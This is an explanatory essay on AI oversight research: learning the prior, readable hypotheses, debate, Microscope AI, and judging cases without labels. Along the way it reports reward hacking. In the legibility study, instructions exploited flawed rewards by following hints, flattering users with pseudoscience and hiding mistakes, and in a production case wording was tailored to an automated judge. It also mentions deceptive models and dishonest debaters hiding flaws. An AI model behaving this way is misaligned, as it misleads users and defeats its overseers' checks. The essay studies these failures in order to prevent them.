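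People can also edit instructions. The researchers had a language model delete the passages that described exploitation and keep the rest, such as advice on finding the best answer or structuring a response. This generally lowered the flawed reward, improved performance on the intended task, and made exploitation less common. A strategy stored in the weights can't be edited this way. Each search produces only one text, so a person could carefully edit it instead.

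The instructions also revealed parts of the reward that weren't flaws. In the flattery task, they often said to direct sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function did require the model to suggest that those users talk to a human. A developer could read such instructions to learn what a reward function encourages, and repair any flaws before using it to train a model's weights.

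### What the instructions left out

In two of the three tasks, no optimised instructions matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. Some of what the model learned in training may be hard to express in words. The optimiser may also have failed to find a good wording, because it makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones. We can't tell from the shortfall alone which explanation is right.

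The instructions can also omit habits the executor already had. In an early version of the self-criticism task, the executor often wrote no criticism even before the search began. The flawed reward already favoured this behaviour, so the instructions didn't need to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to ask for as many objections to each link as possible, which gave the executor something to unlearn. An overseer who doesn't know which bad habits a model started with can't make this correction. Readable instructions therefore contain at most what the search added. A person applying Z has habits too, but other people are likely to share them and notice what Z leaves unstated.

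The deletions didn't always work completely. In a few cases, the main description of the exploit was gone but a leftover kept some of the behaviour going:

- In the hinted questions, some hints looked like grading software. Describing the executor as a program that interacts with such software made it copy the suggested answer more often.
- In the flattery task, a recommendation to use certain technical jargon tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.
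- Worked examples of the unwanted behaviour could also induce it without any explanation.

Exploitation was less frequent than with the full instructions, but it hadn't stopped. The researchers think a careful human reader would probably notice it, which seems right for a page or two of text written by people who know the flaw. That seems less certain when the exploit looks like good style. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the instructions raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, though the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Most reviewers would probably approve such a change because it looks like advice to use standard terms.

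### Examples from a trained model

Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap in reward by combining the two methods. They first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning on the same task, then gave the optimiser examples of its answers. The optimiser could then look for instructions that made the executor behave like the teacher, instead of having to discover good strategies itself. This improved the results even when the optimiser received the teacher's answers without its reasoning.

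The procedure resembles the mug shot study, in which people looked at examples chosen by a network and described the difference in words. Here a language model writes the description, and the executor's score shows whether it is useful. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, the procedure doesn't need access to the teacher's activations, so in principle the teacher could be a model that doesn't use language.

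But the instructions are then a hypothesis about how the teacher behaves, and a high score doesn't guarantee that they describe it accurately. If the teacher relies on snow and the instructions describe a wolf-like face, somebody would have to compare the teacher with the model following the instructions on a photo of a husky on grass to catch the mistake. The photo needs no label, because the models' disagreement is enough to reveal the mistake.

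Long instructions are also hard to check, so Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to remove passages that don't contribute to the reward. In the flattery example, this removed most of the rules about bold type and tone and left the rule for sorting users.

### A guarantee for natural-sounding text

Instructions that fit D may do so by luck, especially if the search has tried many candidates on a few cases. Learning theory offers a partial guarantee. Fix a prior probability P(Z) for every possible text before looking at the m labelled cases, and choose a small probability δ of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is then true that

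error on new cases ≤ error on D + √[(−log P(Z) + log(m/δ)) / (2m)]

A text that does well on D will do almost as well on new cases from the same source if it was fairly probable to begin with or if D is large. There are relatively few probable texts, so it is unlikely that any of them fits D by chance, whereas some of the enormous number of improbable texts almost certainly will.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) used as P(Z) the probability that a language model assigns to the text when given a short introduction to the task. The task was to decide whether online comments were hate speech. The question "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and a much longer question listing race, religion and other characteristics had a probability of about 1 in 10^36. With 300 cases and δ = 0.1, the formula adds 21 percentage points to the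 error of the short question and 39 to that of the long one.

The researchers searched for instructions with the lowest guaranteed error, using a related formula, and arrived at the short question. It was wrong on 13.1% of the training cases and 11.2% of the test cases, with a guaranteed maximum error of 46.8%. When they searched for accuracy alone, they got the long question, which had a lower training error of 8.7% but a higher test error of 14.1%. Its guaranteed maximum error was above 100%, so the guarantee was meaningless. The test errors were too close to show that the short question was better. Still, Madras and colleagues obtained a meaningful guarantee from only 150 to 300 cases, whereas earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues gave much tighter guarantees but needed far more data.

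These results give some support to the idea that natural text generalises better, but they don't help with distribution shift. On Barnes's husky photographs, "Is the ground white?" would get at least as good a guarantee as a question about wolf-like dogs. The formula also holds for any prior fixed in advance, even an unreasonable one, so it can't replace human judgement of plausibility.

### Strategies that people understand once told

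Prompt optimisation can store useful knowledge in text, including knowledge that the model using the text lacked. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recent type of AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used the chip's vector hardware. GPT-4o averaged 4.25%, even after up to ten rounds of corrections, but reached 26.85% with a single set of instructions from GEPA, a prompt optimiser. However, this knowledge already existed in technical manuals, and the feedback to the optimiser could include passages from them.

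The strategies in the legibility study were just as familiar: following a hint, flattering gullible people and keeping quiet about mistakes. Anyone can understand these once they are mentioned. Biddulph and Carroll had built the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for in the instructions and what to delete. The optimiser had also learned from human writing, which contains plenty about all three strategies. The study is therefore good evidence that a search over text can reveal a strategy people hadn't noticed, but much weaker evidence about strategies for which people have no concept.

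To test that, researchers could take a model trained on a subject that nobody has fully explained, such as protein folding, and use its answers to guide the rewriting. They would then give the finished text to people and measure how much better they predict new cases. The test needs people because a language model might succeed even with instructions as misleading as the ones about two numbers. A large improvement would show that text can convey knowledge people lack, but a small one would be harder to interpret, since the optimiser can only propose what it can put into words and may never have generated a text that would work.

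## Hypotheses too large for one person to read

A rule about huskies fits in a sentence, and a page of instructions can noticeably improve a language model. But a large network fitted to billions of cases has learned far more than a page can hold, so people who answer D* from a page of notes may do worse than the network. A Z that matches the network may fill a library, which is more than one person can read.

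Some subjects need much longer hypotheses than others. A few laws of physics sum up years of planetary observations, and one person can read, judge and apply them. But Barnes writes in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. Christiano thought that complex beliefs written as text might be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that predicts people's answers, and he used a text of trillions of words as an example. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words.

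### Unpacking the library on request

Christiano proposed using a second model, M_Z, to produce any part of Z on request, so that Z never has to be written out in full. In the crudest version, the request is a number and M_Z returns the word at that position. Christiano doubted that flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which M_Z explains a complicated idea in terms of slightly simpler ones, then explains those, until it reaches text that a person can read directly. M_Z then has to produce only one step of the explanation at a time.

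He had sketched such a tree before. A person can understand each snippet at the bottom in five seconds, and every idea above the snippets has up to 1,000 parts. An idea two levels up can contain a million snippets, which would take 58 days to read without a break. An idea three levels up can contain a billion, which would take about 160 years. But each snippet is only three steps from the top, so a person can reach it quickly if they know which branches to follow.

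Developers would also have to search through possible libraries for the best one. Christiano proposed describing each library by a short list of numbers that determines which one M_Z produces. A computer can calculate how to adjust these numbers, which it can't do with words. M_Z would learn which libraries are worth trying by imitating people who have a lot of AI assistance. The search would end with a list of numbers, and M_Z would write out only the parts of the text that somebody asked for.

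Such a Z is readable in a weaker sense than a page about huskies, because a person can read any part of it but not all of it.

### Finding the passage that matters

Christiano would use amplification or debate to show a person the relevant parts of Z. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task into parts and hands them to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, the person hands it still larger parts, and the process repeats. Barnes explained on AXRP that the final model should be equivalent to a big tree of people who each do a little of the work. In debate, two models propose different answers and criticise each other's, and a person judges between them.

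The debaters would argue about how to label a photograph, assuming everything in Z is true. One might quote a passage on the faces of huskies, and the other a passage on how malamutes differ. The judge would read both passages and look at the photograph. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this process to consulting Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. It treats labeling as the easier half of the problem, because each case probably depends on only a small part of Z.

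The debaters could also skip Z and quote the cases in D directly. But to check a claim that dogs with a certain ear shape are nearly always huskies, the debate would then have to cover a huge number of photographs, and do so again whenever a similar question came up. With Z, the developers go through D only once. Barnes argues that debate without Z could answer the same questions only by including sections as long as the whole training set, which she considers a ridiculous amount of computation.

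The models that help people use the library are also neural networks and could generalise badly from D to D*. Christiano would therefore train them on cases from D* too. This is possible because they only have to imitate an assisted person.

Z may also contain passages that nobody needs for D. A false passage about huskies on grass doesn't worsen the fit if every husky in D stands on snow. Christiano suggests that a model trained to help judge the prior would have an incentive to look up such passages, since it could use them to show that Z is needlessly complicated. But then the prior is the only protection against them, so somebody has to be able to judge how plausible all of Z is.

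### The probability that everything in Z is true

According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the most direct reading of the prior is the probability that every statement M_Z can produce is true. This probability shrinks quickly as the number of statements grows. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, the probability that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A single statement that is certainly false makes the probability zero.

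The search can work with low priors, since any detailed account of the world is improbable and the search only compares one Z with another. But people can't tell how low the prior is. If the 1,000 statements all reword a single claim, the probability that they are all true is 0.99 instead of 0.00004. These two priors differ by about 10 points in natural logarithms. In the husky example, where each photograph gave the white-pixel rule an invented advantage of 0.0208, it would take about 480 photographs to contribute that much. With a million statements, the gap grows to about 10,050 points, or some 480,000 photographs. An error of that size in the prior could easily decide which Z the search selects.

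Probability theory gives an exact formula for the prior of statements s₁ to s₁₀₀₀:

P(Z) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s₁₀₀₀ | s₁, s₂, …, s₉₉₉)

Each factor is the probability of one statement given all the earlier ones. The second factor is easy to judge, but judging the last requires keeping 999 statements in mind. Barnes suggested asking people only whether a small change makes Z more or less plausible, but this has the same problem, because adding a statement multiplies the prior by the probability of that statement given everything already in Z. Ngo made this objection to Barnes, arguing that nobody can build up the prior piece by piece when the pieces may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

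People could still judge the library one statement at a time if every statement were nearly certain. If each of the 1,000 statements has at most one chance in 100,000 of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 1%, however they are related. But regularities that nobody knew before, which are the reason for having Z, will rarely deserve that much confidence.

### Why small groups of statements can mislead

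*Learning the smooth prior* (2022), by the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, discusses whether people could judge a whole hypothesis by judging small groups of its statements. Irving is hopeful because people do judge entire books. He thinks they support these judgements with arguments that each involve only a few statements, because the connections among a few statements are simple enough to think through. One version of the idea assumes that we can compute the prior of Z from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some fixed n.

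Taken literally, this assumption is false, as a roll of a four-sided die shows. A is the statement that the roll is 1 or 2, and B is the statement that it is 1 or 3. We consider two possibilities for a third statement, C.

| Probability of | If C means "2 or 3" | If C means "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A and B | 1/4 (a roll of 1) | 1/4 (a roll of 1) |
| A and C | 1/4 (a roll of 2) | 1/4 (a roll of 1) |
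| B and C | 1/4 (a roll of 3) | 1/4 (a roll of 1) |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1/4 (a roll of 1) |

Someone who knows the probability of every statement and of every pair still can't tell whether the three statements contradict each other. (*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a slightly different pair of examples, in which C has a different probability on its own.)

Judging larger groups of statements doesn't fix this. Suppose someone tosses ten fair coins and retosses all ten until the number of heads is even. The chance of ten heads is then 1 in 512. If they instead retoss until the number is odd, ten heads can't happen. In both cases, any nine of the coins behave like nine independent fair coins. So a judge who could assess every group of nine statements still couldn't tell whether all ten can be true.

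We wouldn't expect a book about dogs to be written like this, so we could try a weaker assumption. Each statement would depend directly on only a few others and be independent of the rest once we know whether those few are true. The length of the library would then matter much less, because people could judge each statement together with the few it depends on.

### From huskies to ripe tomatoes

Irving also argues against this assumption. A model like M_Z probably generates each statement from a point in a continuous space of numbers. Suppose one point produces the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and another produces the statement that ripe tomatoes are usually red. If we move from the first point to the second in tiny steps, the statements should change gradually. "Large" becomes "big", then "looks like a wolf" becomes "is closely related to wolves", and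 after many more changes we get the statement about tomatoes.

Each statement on this path is almost equivalent to the next, but the first and last are unrelated. So a statement can have far more closely related statements than a small fixed n, and smaller steps add even more. The path also has no natural place to divide into separate topics, because the two statements next to any cut are closely related.

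We also can't ignore how claims are related. If people treated 100 rewordings of a 99% likely claim as independent, they would give them a joint probability of 37%, and Z would seem less plausible just because it repeated a claim.

The number of grammatical sentences of a given length is finite, so the steps can't become arbitrarily small. But n would have to be small for a person to judge each group, and a model could easily produce hundreds of related statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Bowman and colleagues had already used a language model to move between sentences in much this way, with messier results than in Irving's example. One of their paths went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If M_Z output both as true, the prior of Z would be zero. M_Z might therefore have to give each statement a probability, which would make the prior of Z even harder to define.

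These arguments rule out some simple ways to calculate the prior, but they don't show that people can't estimate it. Most sets of statements are less misleading than the dice and coins. Irving and Shah want to find out which patterns of dependence make small groups of statements misleading. Developers might then be able to keep those patterns out of Z, or prove that anyone who exploits them can be answered with a simple counterargument.

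### Debating the whole library

Debate may fail to supply such counterarguments for a large library. In the die example, a dishonest debater could cite the three pairs as evidence that A, B and C can all be true, and the honest debater would only have to go through the four possible rolls to refute this. In a library of a million statements, a reply this short may not exist, or the honest debater may be unable to find it.

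Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe this problem from experiments with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In a simplified example, the question is whether RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography, has smaller factors. The honest debater cites a reliable test showing that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048.

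Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. But for the physics questions they studied, they could construct flawed arguments that they saw no way to distinguish from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

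The judge can always check some steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, 50 random checks will find the flaw only 5% of the time. But if the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 50 checks will find a wrong step in a bad argument more than 99% of the time. So random checks work well for arguments whose conclusions still hold when a few steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano fear that if debaters can't be relied on to find the flaws, these are the only large arguments that debate can establish.

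The claim that everything in Z is true is false if Z contains a single error, so it is about the worst case for debate. Debating whether Z is mostly right would help, but Bayes' rule requires a probability for the hypothesis that people actually use to predict, and "mostly right" doesn't tell them which passages to rely on.

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to write down, even though the system's own version is short. Because of this length, debaters can follow only a few branches of the long version, and a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in the rest.

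This limit of debate was part of the motivation for learning the prior. Barnes and Christiano mention it as a possible way to trust what models have learned from data when debate can't verify it case by case. But once Z is a library, people need amplification or debate to judge its prior, so the scheme depends on the tools whose weakness it was meant to make up for. The dependence is only partial, because looking up a passage about huskies is a much smaller job than vouching for the whole library.

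A partial remedy would be to judge only the passages that people need. Developers could take a random sample of D*, record which passages the debaters cite for those cases, and lower the score of Z whenever people find one of them implausible. This requires no labels, and people would catch an instruction to look for snow. They would miss false passages that sound sensible, and sets of passages that are plausible individually but not together.

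### A network with written notes

Barnes's alternative to a library of text is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes can be short because, as with her blind labeller, the network itself identifies ears and tails from the pixels.

The search also becomes easier, because developers can start from a network already fitted to D, which will contain useful features of dogs, and then adjust its weights and the notes together. The human prior now applies to the network and notes together, so people ask whether the network's structure makes sense if the notes are right. For example, they could reject the combination as implausible if a strong signal from the part labelled "snow" activates the part labelled "husky" with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. This depends on the notes being faithful, since a snow detector labelled "wolf-like face" would raise no suspicion.

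The connections in the network might also make the prior easier to judge. They show which parts feed into which, so a reviewer can look at one part together with its inputs instead of having to work out which of a million sentences are relevant. In practice, though, a part may have thousands of inputs, and Barnes says it isn't clear what notes would let a person judge the plausibility of a computation or access all of its knowledge.

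Leaving parts unexplained also has a drawback, because the network's inductive bias then determines how those parts behave on new cases. An ear detector fitted to D may rely on the contrast between a dark ear and white snow, and fail on grass. Sighted people can catch this by looking at some photographs from D*, because they can recognise an ear even if they can't name the breed. But if the part detects a property of proteins that nobody has noticed before, everyone is like the blind labeller and can't make this check.

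### Microscope AI

A network with notes is close to Microscope AI, a proposal by Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally. In Barnes's paraphrase, developers train a model, use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned, and use that knowledge to help people do tasks. They never use the model itself for the tasks. This is appealing for safety because nobody has to deploy a system that might act on goals of its own, and people can inspect what they have learned before they rely on it.

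The studies with the grandmasters and the mug shots were small examples of this. Barnes mentions another, the OpenAI Microscope, which collects various kinds of picture for every important neuron and layer in several vision networks. She reports that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, but it's unclear whether such tools could convey everything a model has learned.

Microscope AI differs from learning the prior mainly in the order of its steps. In Microscope AI, developers first train a network in the ordinary way and then try to extract something readable from it. Learning the prior searches among readable things from the start. The order matters if ordinary training produces a network that relies on snow to identify huskies. A microscope might reveal the snow, and people could then discard that knowledge, but they would still have no description of a husky if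 the network had never had to learn one. A search that takes the human prior into account could select a network that recognises the dog. Both approaches fail if the network's knowledge has no form that people can understand.

### If Z turns out to be the weights

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano wrote in a comment that a network's weights are already a condensed form of D. He expected Z to be roughly the same size as the weights, because Z only has to compete with the network. He no longer favoured having another model write out everything the network has learned, and thought Z would have to reflect the network's structure. He added that this might in some sense restate the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a similar opinion from Irving, that Z will probably end up being the weights.

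The weights fit D very well, but a person can't judge them as a hypothesis. A connection strength of 0.37 between two units is neither true nor false, so nobody can judge how plausible it is. People could judge a set of claims about what the weights do, but somebody would have to produce and check those claims. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that learning the prior might then reduce to a version of Microscope AI.

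If Z is a network with notes, people run the network and trust the notes, so overseers have to worry about whether the notes are faithful to the network. They didn't have this worry with a text, because people made the predictions themselves. The search may still help the developers, who can choose among many networks that fit D and prefer one whose structure looks sensible. But they can only judge the parts that people have examined and understood.

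Christiano set aside the question of size at first by assuming that a person has plenty of time to study a Z as large as the network. He expected the extension to people with less time to be straightforward. That seems optimistic, because the difficulties with conjunctions and hidden flaws arise mainly from a lack of time. But he may be right to start there, since even a reader with centuries to study a list of seven billion weights would learn nothing from it without some way to tell what the weights mean.

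Another possibility is to calculate what a network will do without reading it. ARC is looking for methods that use a network's weights to estimate some property of its behaviour, such as its average error on a set of inputs, without running it on examples. An overseer might use such a method to estimate how often a network would call a dog on grass a husky. The estimate could be a useful warning, but people couldn't use it to classify a new dog. ARC also says that its programme still needs, among other things, a way to deal with realistic inputs.

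In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving doubts that anyone can communicate a model's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption, such as that small groups of statements are enough. He sees two ways an overseer could still be safe. The simplified probabilities might be so good that whatever they leave out is too small to matter. Otherwise, developers would need something like a solution to the problem of the diamond in the vault, and would have to restrict the model to acting on the knowledge that people can read.

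The first option requires a way to measure what the simplification leaves out, but D* has no labels to measure it with. The second could be a large loss, because the model would lose whatever people can't read, such as the unnamed half of what the mug shot network had learned.

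## Judging cases that have no reliable labels

Once people have chosen a readable hypothesis Z, they have to rely on it in D*, where no label will show them their mistakes. A good score on D doesn't justify this by itself. It also has to be true that:

1. Z fits D because it describes a real pattern, and not because of a coincidence in how somebody collected the cases.
2. The pattern continues in D*.
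3. People apply Z correctly to new cases.
4. The model that learns to imitate these people gives the answers they would have given.
5. Somebody catches the rare answers that would do great harm.

### Good fits for bad reasons

Statistical tests can rule out luck in one sample, but not a coincidence that affects the whole source. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) lists as a novel finding that people use phrases such as "alternative facts" in stories significantly more often than AI systems do. The phrase became famous in American politics in 2017, so the finding may only reflect when people wrote these stories. Drawing more stories from the same collection wouldn't reveal this.

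Learning the prior relies on people to find such a hypothesis implausible, or to restrict it to "this collection", as with the snow. But their sense of plausibility may be worthless on a subject they don't understand. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both sides in *Literature Meets Data*. They had language models propose hypotheses about questions such as how to recognise a fake hotel review. In one version, the model learned only from labelled examples. In another, it also revised its hypotheses to take account of published research, a rough stand-in for what people already believe. A model then applied the hypotheses to cases that differed systematically from the examples.

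On hotel reviews from other cities and websites, the research raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% with GPT-4o-mini and from 62.1% to 72.2% with Llama 3.1. It contained few usable clues for telling AI-written stories from human ones, and revising the hypotheses to fit it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on that task from 81.7% to 55.3%. Using both sets of hypotheses without revising either gave 83.0%. This suggests keeping an odd hypothesis that fits the data well alongside the plausible one, at least until people can test them against each other.

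Thirty people with graduate degrees in the social sciences also rated how plausible they found three systems' hypotheses about fake reviews. The system with the highest average rating (4.2 out of 5) was also the most accurate on the reviews from other cities. Of the other two, the system rated 3.7 was only 53.0% accurate with GPT-4o-mini, which is close to guessing, while the system rated 3.3 was 61.6% accurate. Three systems are too few to settle how well plausibility predicts transfer, but hypotheses can be rated fairly plausible and still transfer poorly.

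### Patterns that expire

One of Liu and colleagues' hypotheses is that people write conversationally while AI systems tend to be formal. This pattern may be real in stories by GPT-4o-mini, but it could disappear when developers change their models or a user asks for a chatty story. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people in general still don't do reliably better than chance at distinguishing AI content from human content. Publishing a hypothesis can also make it false. Another of their hypotheses is that truthful hotel reviews mention specific dates, and people who write fake reviews could start adding dates after reading it.

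Past data cannot rule this out, but when a hypothesis is readable, people can ask what the pattern depends on. The rule about formal language depends on how developers currently train their models, so an overseer can anticipate that it may fail on next year's models and check it again.

This reply is weakest where the hypothesis is most novel. People know roughly what causes a writing style, so they can say when a rule about it should fail. But if Z describes a regularity in protein data that nobody can explain, people can't say which proteins it should cover.

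### Deciding with and without a hypothesis

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people can use such hypotheses. They recruited 60 participants online, who each judged 14 texts and earned a 10-cent bonus for every right answer. Some participants, chosen at random, were given three hypotheses to help them. For AI-written stories, average accuracy was 73% with the hypotheses and 59% without them (p = 0.01). For fake hotel reviews, it was 65% with them and 57% without (p = 0.04). Participants with hypotheses reported using at least one of them on more than 90% of the texts.

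This is decent evidence that reading a machine-generated hypothesis can improve untrained people's judgments. It doesn't show that the improvement transfers to systematically different cases, because only the results for language models separate those from familiar ones. The hypotheses also contained fairly familiar ideas, such as that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI systems.

A hypothesis that works for one reader may not work for another. Hypotheses that Llama wrote about AI-written stories gave 81.3% accuracy when Llama applied them to stories from a different source, but only 57.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. That was the worst case, and in 11 of 20 comparisons changing the reader lowered accuracy by less than five points. Still, the risk of a large drop is a good reason to measure the fit of Z with the people who will use it, as learning the prior does, instead of with a convenient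 model.

A newer, larger experiment had more mixed results. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether a chatbot's last response in a conversation was toxic. The majority verdict of a large pool of raters counted as the right answer. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group from that pool, and judged seven conversations with each of four kinds of additional help.

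| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Sentences from HypotheSAEs | 48.0% |
| A model's prediction, without reasons | 48.2% |
| Hints from a model trained to add to the group's verdict | 60.9% |

Each hint named a pattern in the conversation, such as promoting violence, and gave an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. The predictions without reasons contained at least as much information in theory, but participants did no better with them than with no help. This suggests that people need a reason they can check to make good use of what a model has learned.

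The hints are not readable hypotheses in the full sense, because people need the model to produce new ones for every conversation. The result for HypotheSAEs is closer to a test of Z, but even ideal use of its sentences would have raised accuracy only from 84.7% to 85.4%. The first figure is the accuracy of the group's verdict across the dataset. If the sampled conversations were typical, participants who copied that verdict would have beaten everyone in the table, including those who saw hints. All the conversations also came from the dataset used to train the hint model, so this experiment didn't test transfer to a different kind of case either.

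Explanations can also make people worse at judging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives a preregistered prediction that more persuasive explanations from a language model would lower people's accuracy and make them follow the model more often. Learning the prior partly protects against this, since a Z that persuades people of wrong answers will lose points on D, but there is no penalty for a passage that misleads them only about D*.

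### Average quality and rare failures

People can answer only a sample of D*, so a model has to imitate them on the rest. One commenter on Christiano's proposal asked whether this imitation brings back the problem the proposal was meant to solve, because the model is a neural network with its own strange prior. Christiano replied that the prior does little harm here because the developers can draw as many random cases from D* as they like. The model therefore answers the same kind of case it trained on, which neural networks do well.

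The developers can check this with another random sample. If people who use Z judge 90% of the cases correctly, and the model agrees with them on 95%, then the model judges at least 85% correctly.

However, a model that does well on average can still give rare catastrophic answers. Suppose the model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more cases. A second commenter pointed out that it could have a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would then have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. A third commenter added that, with limited data, training could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves on a small percentage of cases.

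Christiano agreed that the scheme bounds only average quality, and that developers need another way to handle failures too rare to appear in training. Checking more answers rules out rare failures only slowly. After 1,000 checked answers without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million answers.

He argued that the scheme is still a necessary first step. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause rare failures and then train the model on them. But this requires them to recognise a failure, and on D* without Z they can't tell good answers from bad ones. He wanted to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which some extension of adversarial training might then solve. He also noted that the cases a model is used on will drift away from those it was trained on, as they do for any neural network.

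That seems right, but adversarial training against people's answers only finds cases where the model's answer differs from what people with Z would say. If Z is wrong about some rare kind of case, a model that imitates them perfectly will repeat the mistake.

### Hiding labels from a harder group

An overseer can simulate the step from D to D* with labels she already has. She picks a group of cases in D that differs from the rest in a way D* might, such as cases from later years, from another hospital, or that needed an expensive expert. She hides that group's labels and uses the remaining cases to search for Z. People then apply Z to the hidden group, and she checks their answers against the labels. To see how much Z helped, she compares their accuracy with that of other people who judged the same cases without it.

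Liu and colleagues' tests with language models come close to this. They tested hypotheses about hotel reviews on reviews from different cities and websites. To detect signs of stress in online posts, they drew hypotheses from forums about trauma, anxiety and domestic violence, then tested them on forums about relationships and homelessness. The best hypotheses were mostly about as accurate on the new sources as on the familiar ones, and sometimes more accurate. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on hotel reviews was 70.8% for the familiar source and 77.8% for the new ones.

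This is encouraging, but it also means the new reviews were no harder than the old ones, so the test may have been easy. The hidden group has to be difficult in the same way as D*, and the overseer may not know what makes D* difficult. She also has to keep the group's labels hidden from the search, because trying twenty hypotheses on the group and keeping the best would in effect add the group to D.

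### Looking where two hypotheses disagree

Comparing two hypotheses directly on D* avoids having to guess which labelled group resembles it. Suppose D* contains 10,000 photographs and the overseer wants to know which of them show huskies. She applies the wolf rule and the white-pixel rule to all of them, and the rules give different answers for 1,200. Every answer is yes or no, so exactly one rule is right about each of these. On the other 8,800 photographs, both are right or both are wrong. If d is the share of photographs in dispute, and p is the share of disputes in which the wolf rule is right, then

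accuracy of wolf rule − accuracy of white-pixel rule = d × (2p − 1)

She picks 30 disputed photographs at random and pays for DNA tests on the dogs in them. The wolf rule gets 24 of them right. With d = 0.12 and p = 0.8, the wolf rule is about 7.2 percentage points more accurate on D*. Thirty photographs from all of D* would have included only three or four disputed ones, too few to choose between the rules with any confidence.

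Both rules could still make the same mistake, for example about malamutes on snow. So she also tests the dogs in 50 undisputed photographs and finds that both rules are right about 47.

| Photographs | Share of D* | Wolf rule right | White-pixel rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 12% | 80% | 20% |
| Undisputed | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

Eighty tests have given her a usable estimate for 10,000 photographs, although with samples this small the figures could easily be off by several points.

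Often nobody can supply the right answer for a case in D*, but an experiment may create a similar case whose answer is known. For example, the huskies in D are already labelled, and moving a husky onto a lawn doesn't change its breed. The overseer can photograph some of them on a lawn and get labelled cases of a kind that D lacked.

A few such cases can outweigh a lot of ordinary data. In the invented example where 332 photographs on snow favoured the white-pixel rule over the sensible wolf rule, people gave a correct label a probability of 0.95 under the wolf rule and 0.97 under the white-pixel rule. On grass, someone who accepts the white-pixel rule should give the label "husky" a probability of only 0.03. Two photographs of huskies on grass therefore favour the wolf rule by (0.95 / 0.03)², or about 1,000 to 1, which cancels the white-pixel rule's advantage from the 332 photographs.

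Readability matters here because people have to know what the hypotheses claim before they can think of testing them on a photograph taken on a lawn. Two networks without readable hypotheses would also disagree about some photographs, but somebody would have to work out that the ground was the reason. The approach fails when all the candidate hypotheses share a mistake, or when nobody can run the experiment that would tell them apart, as with most forecasts about the next thirty years.

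### Specialists who can only rule answers out

People can sometimes reject an answer in D* without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such rejections to score a model on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For each question, they pick an option at random and ask a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct.

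Let K be the number of options, and let q be the share of rejections in which the model had avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimated accuracy of the model is

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A rejection contains less information than a right answer, so the overseer needs more of them to get an equally precise estimate, by a factor of

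1 + (K − 2) / A

In this example, about 3.9 rejections are as useful as one right answer. Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial questions and used the estimate as a signal for improving AI systems automatically.

The formula assumes that specialists are chosen at random and never reject the right answer. If just 5% of the rejections in the example were mistaken, the estimate would drop from 70% to 61%.

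This method has the great advantage of scoring the model directly on D*, so nobody has to assume that anything carries over from D. It suits cases where the necessary knowledge exists but is spread across different people. If no specialist knows the regularity behind the right answer, nobody may be able to rule out the wrong ones. A readable hypothesis could help specialists reject more wrong answers. For example, a cardiologist who has examined and accepted a new hypothesis about heart disease could use it to rule out answers on which she previously had no opinion.

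### Rewards read from a model's activations

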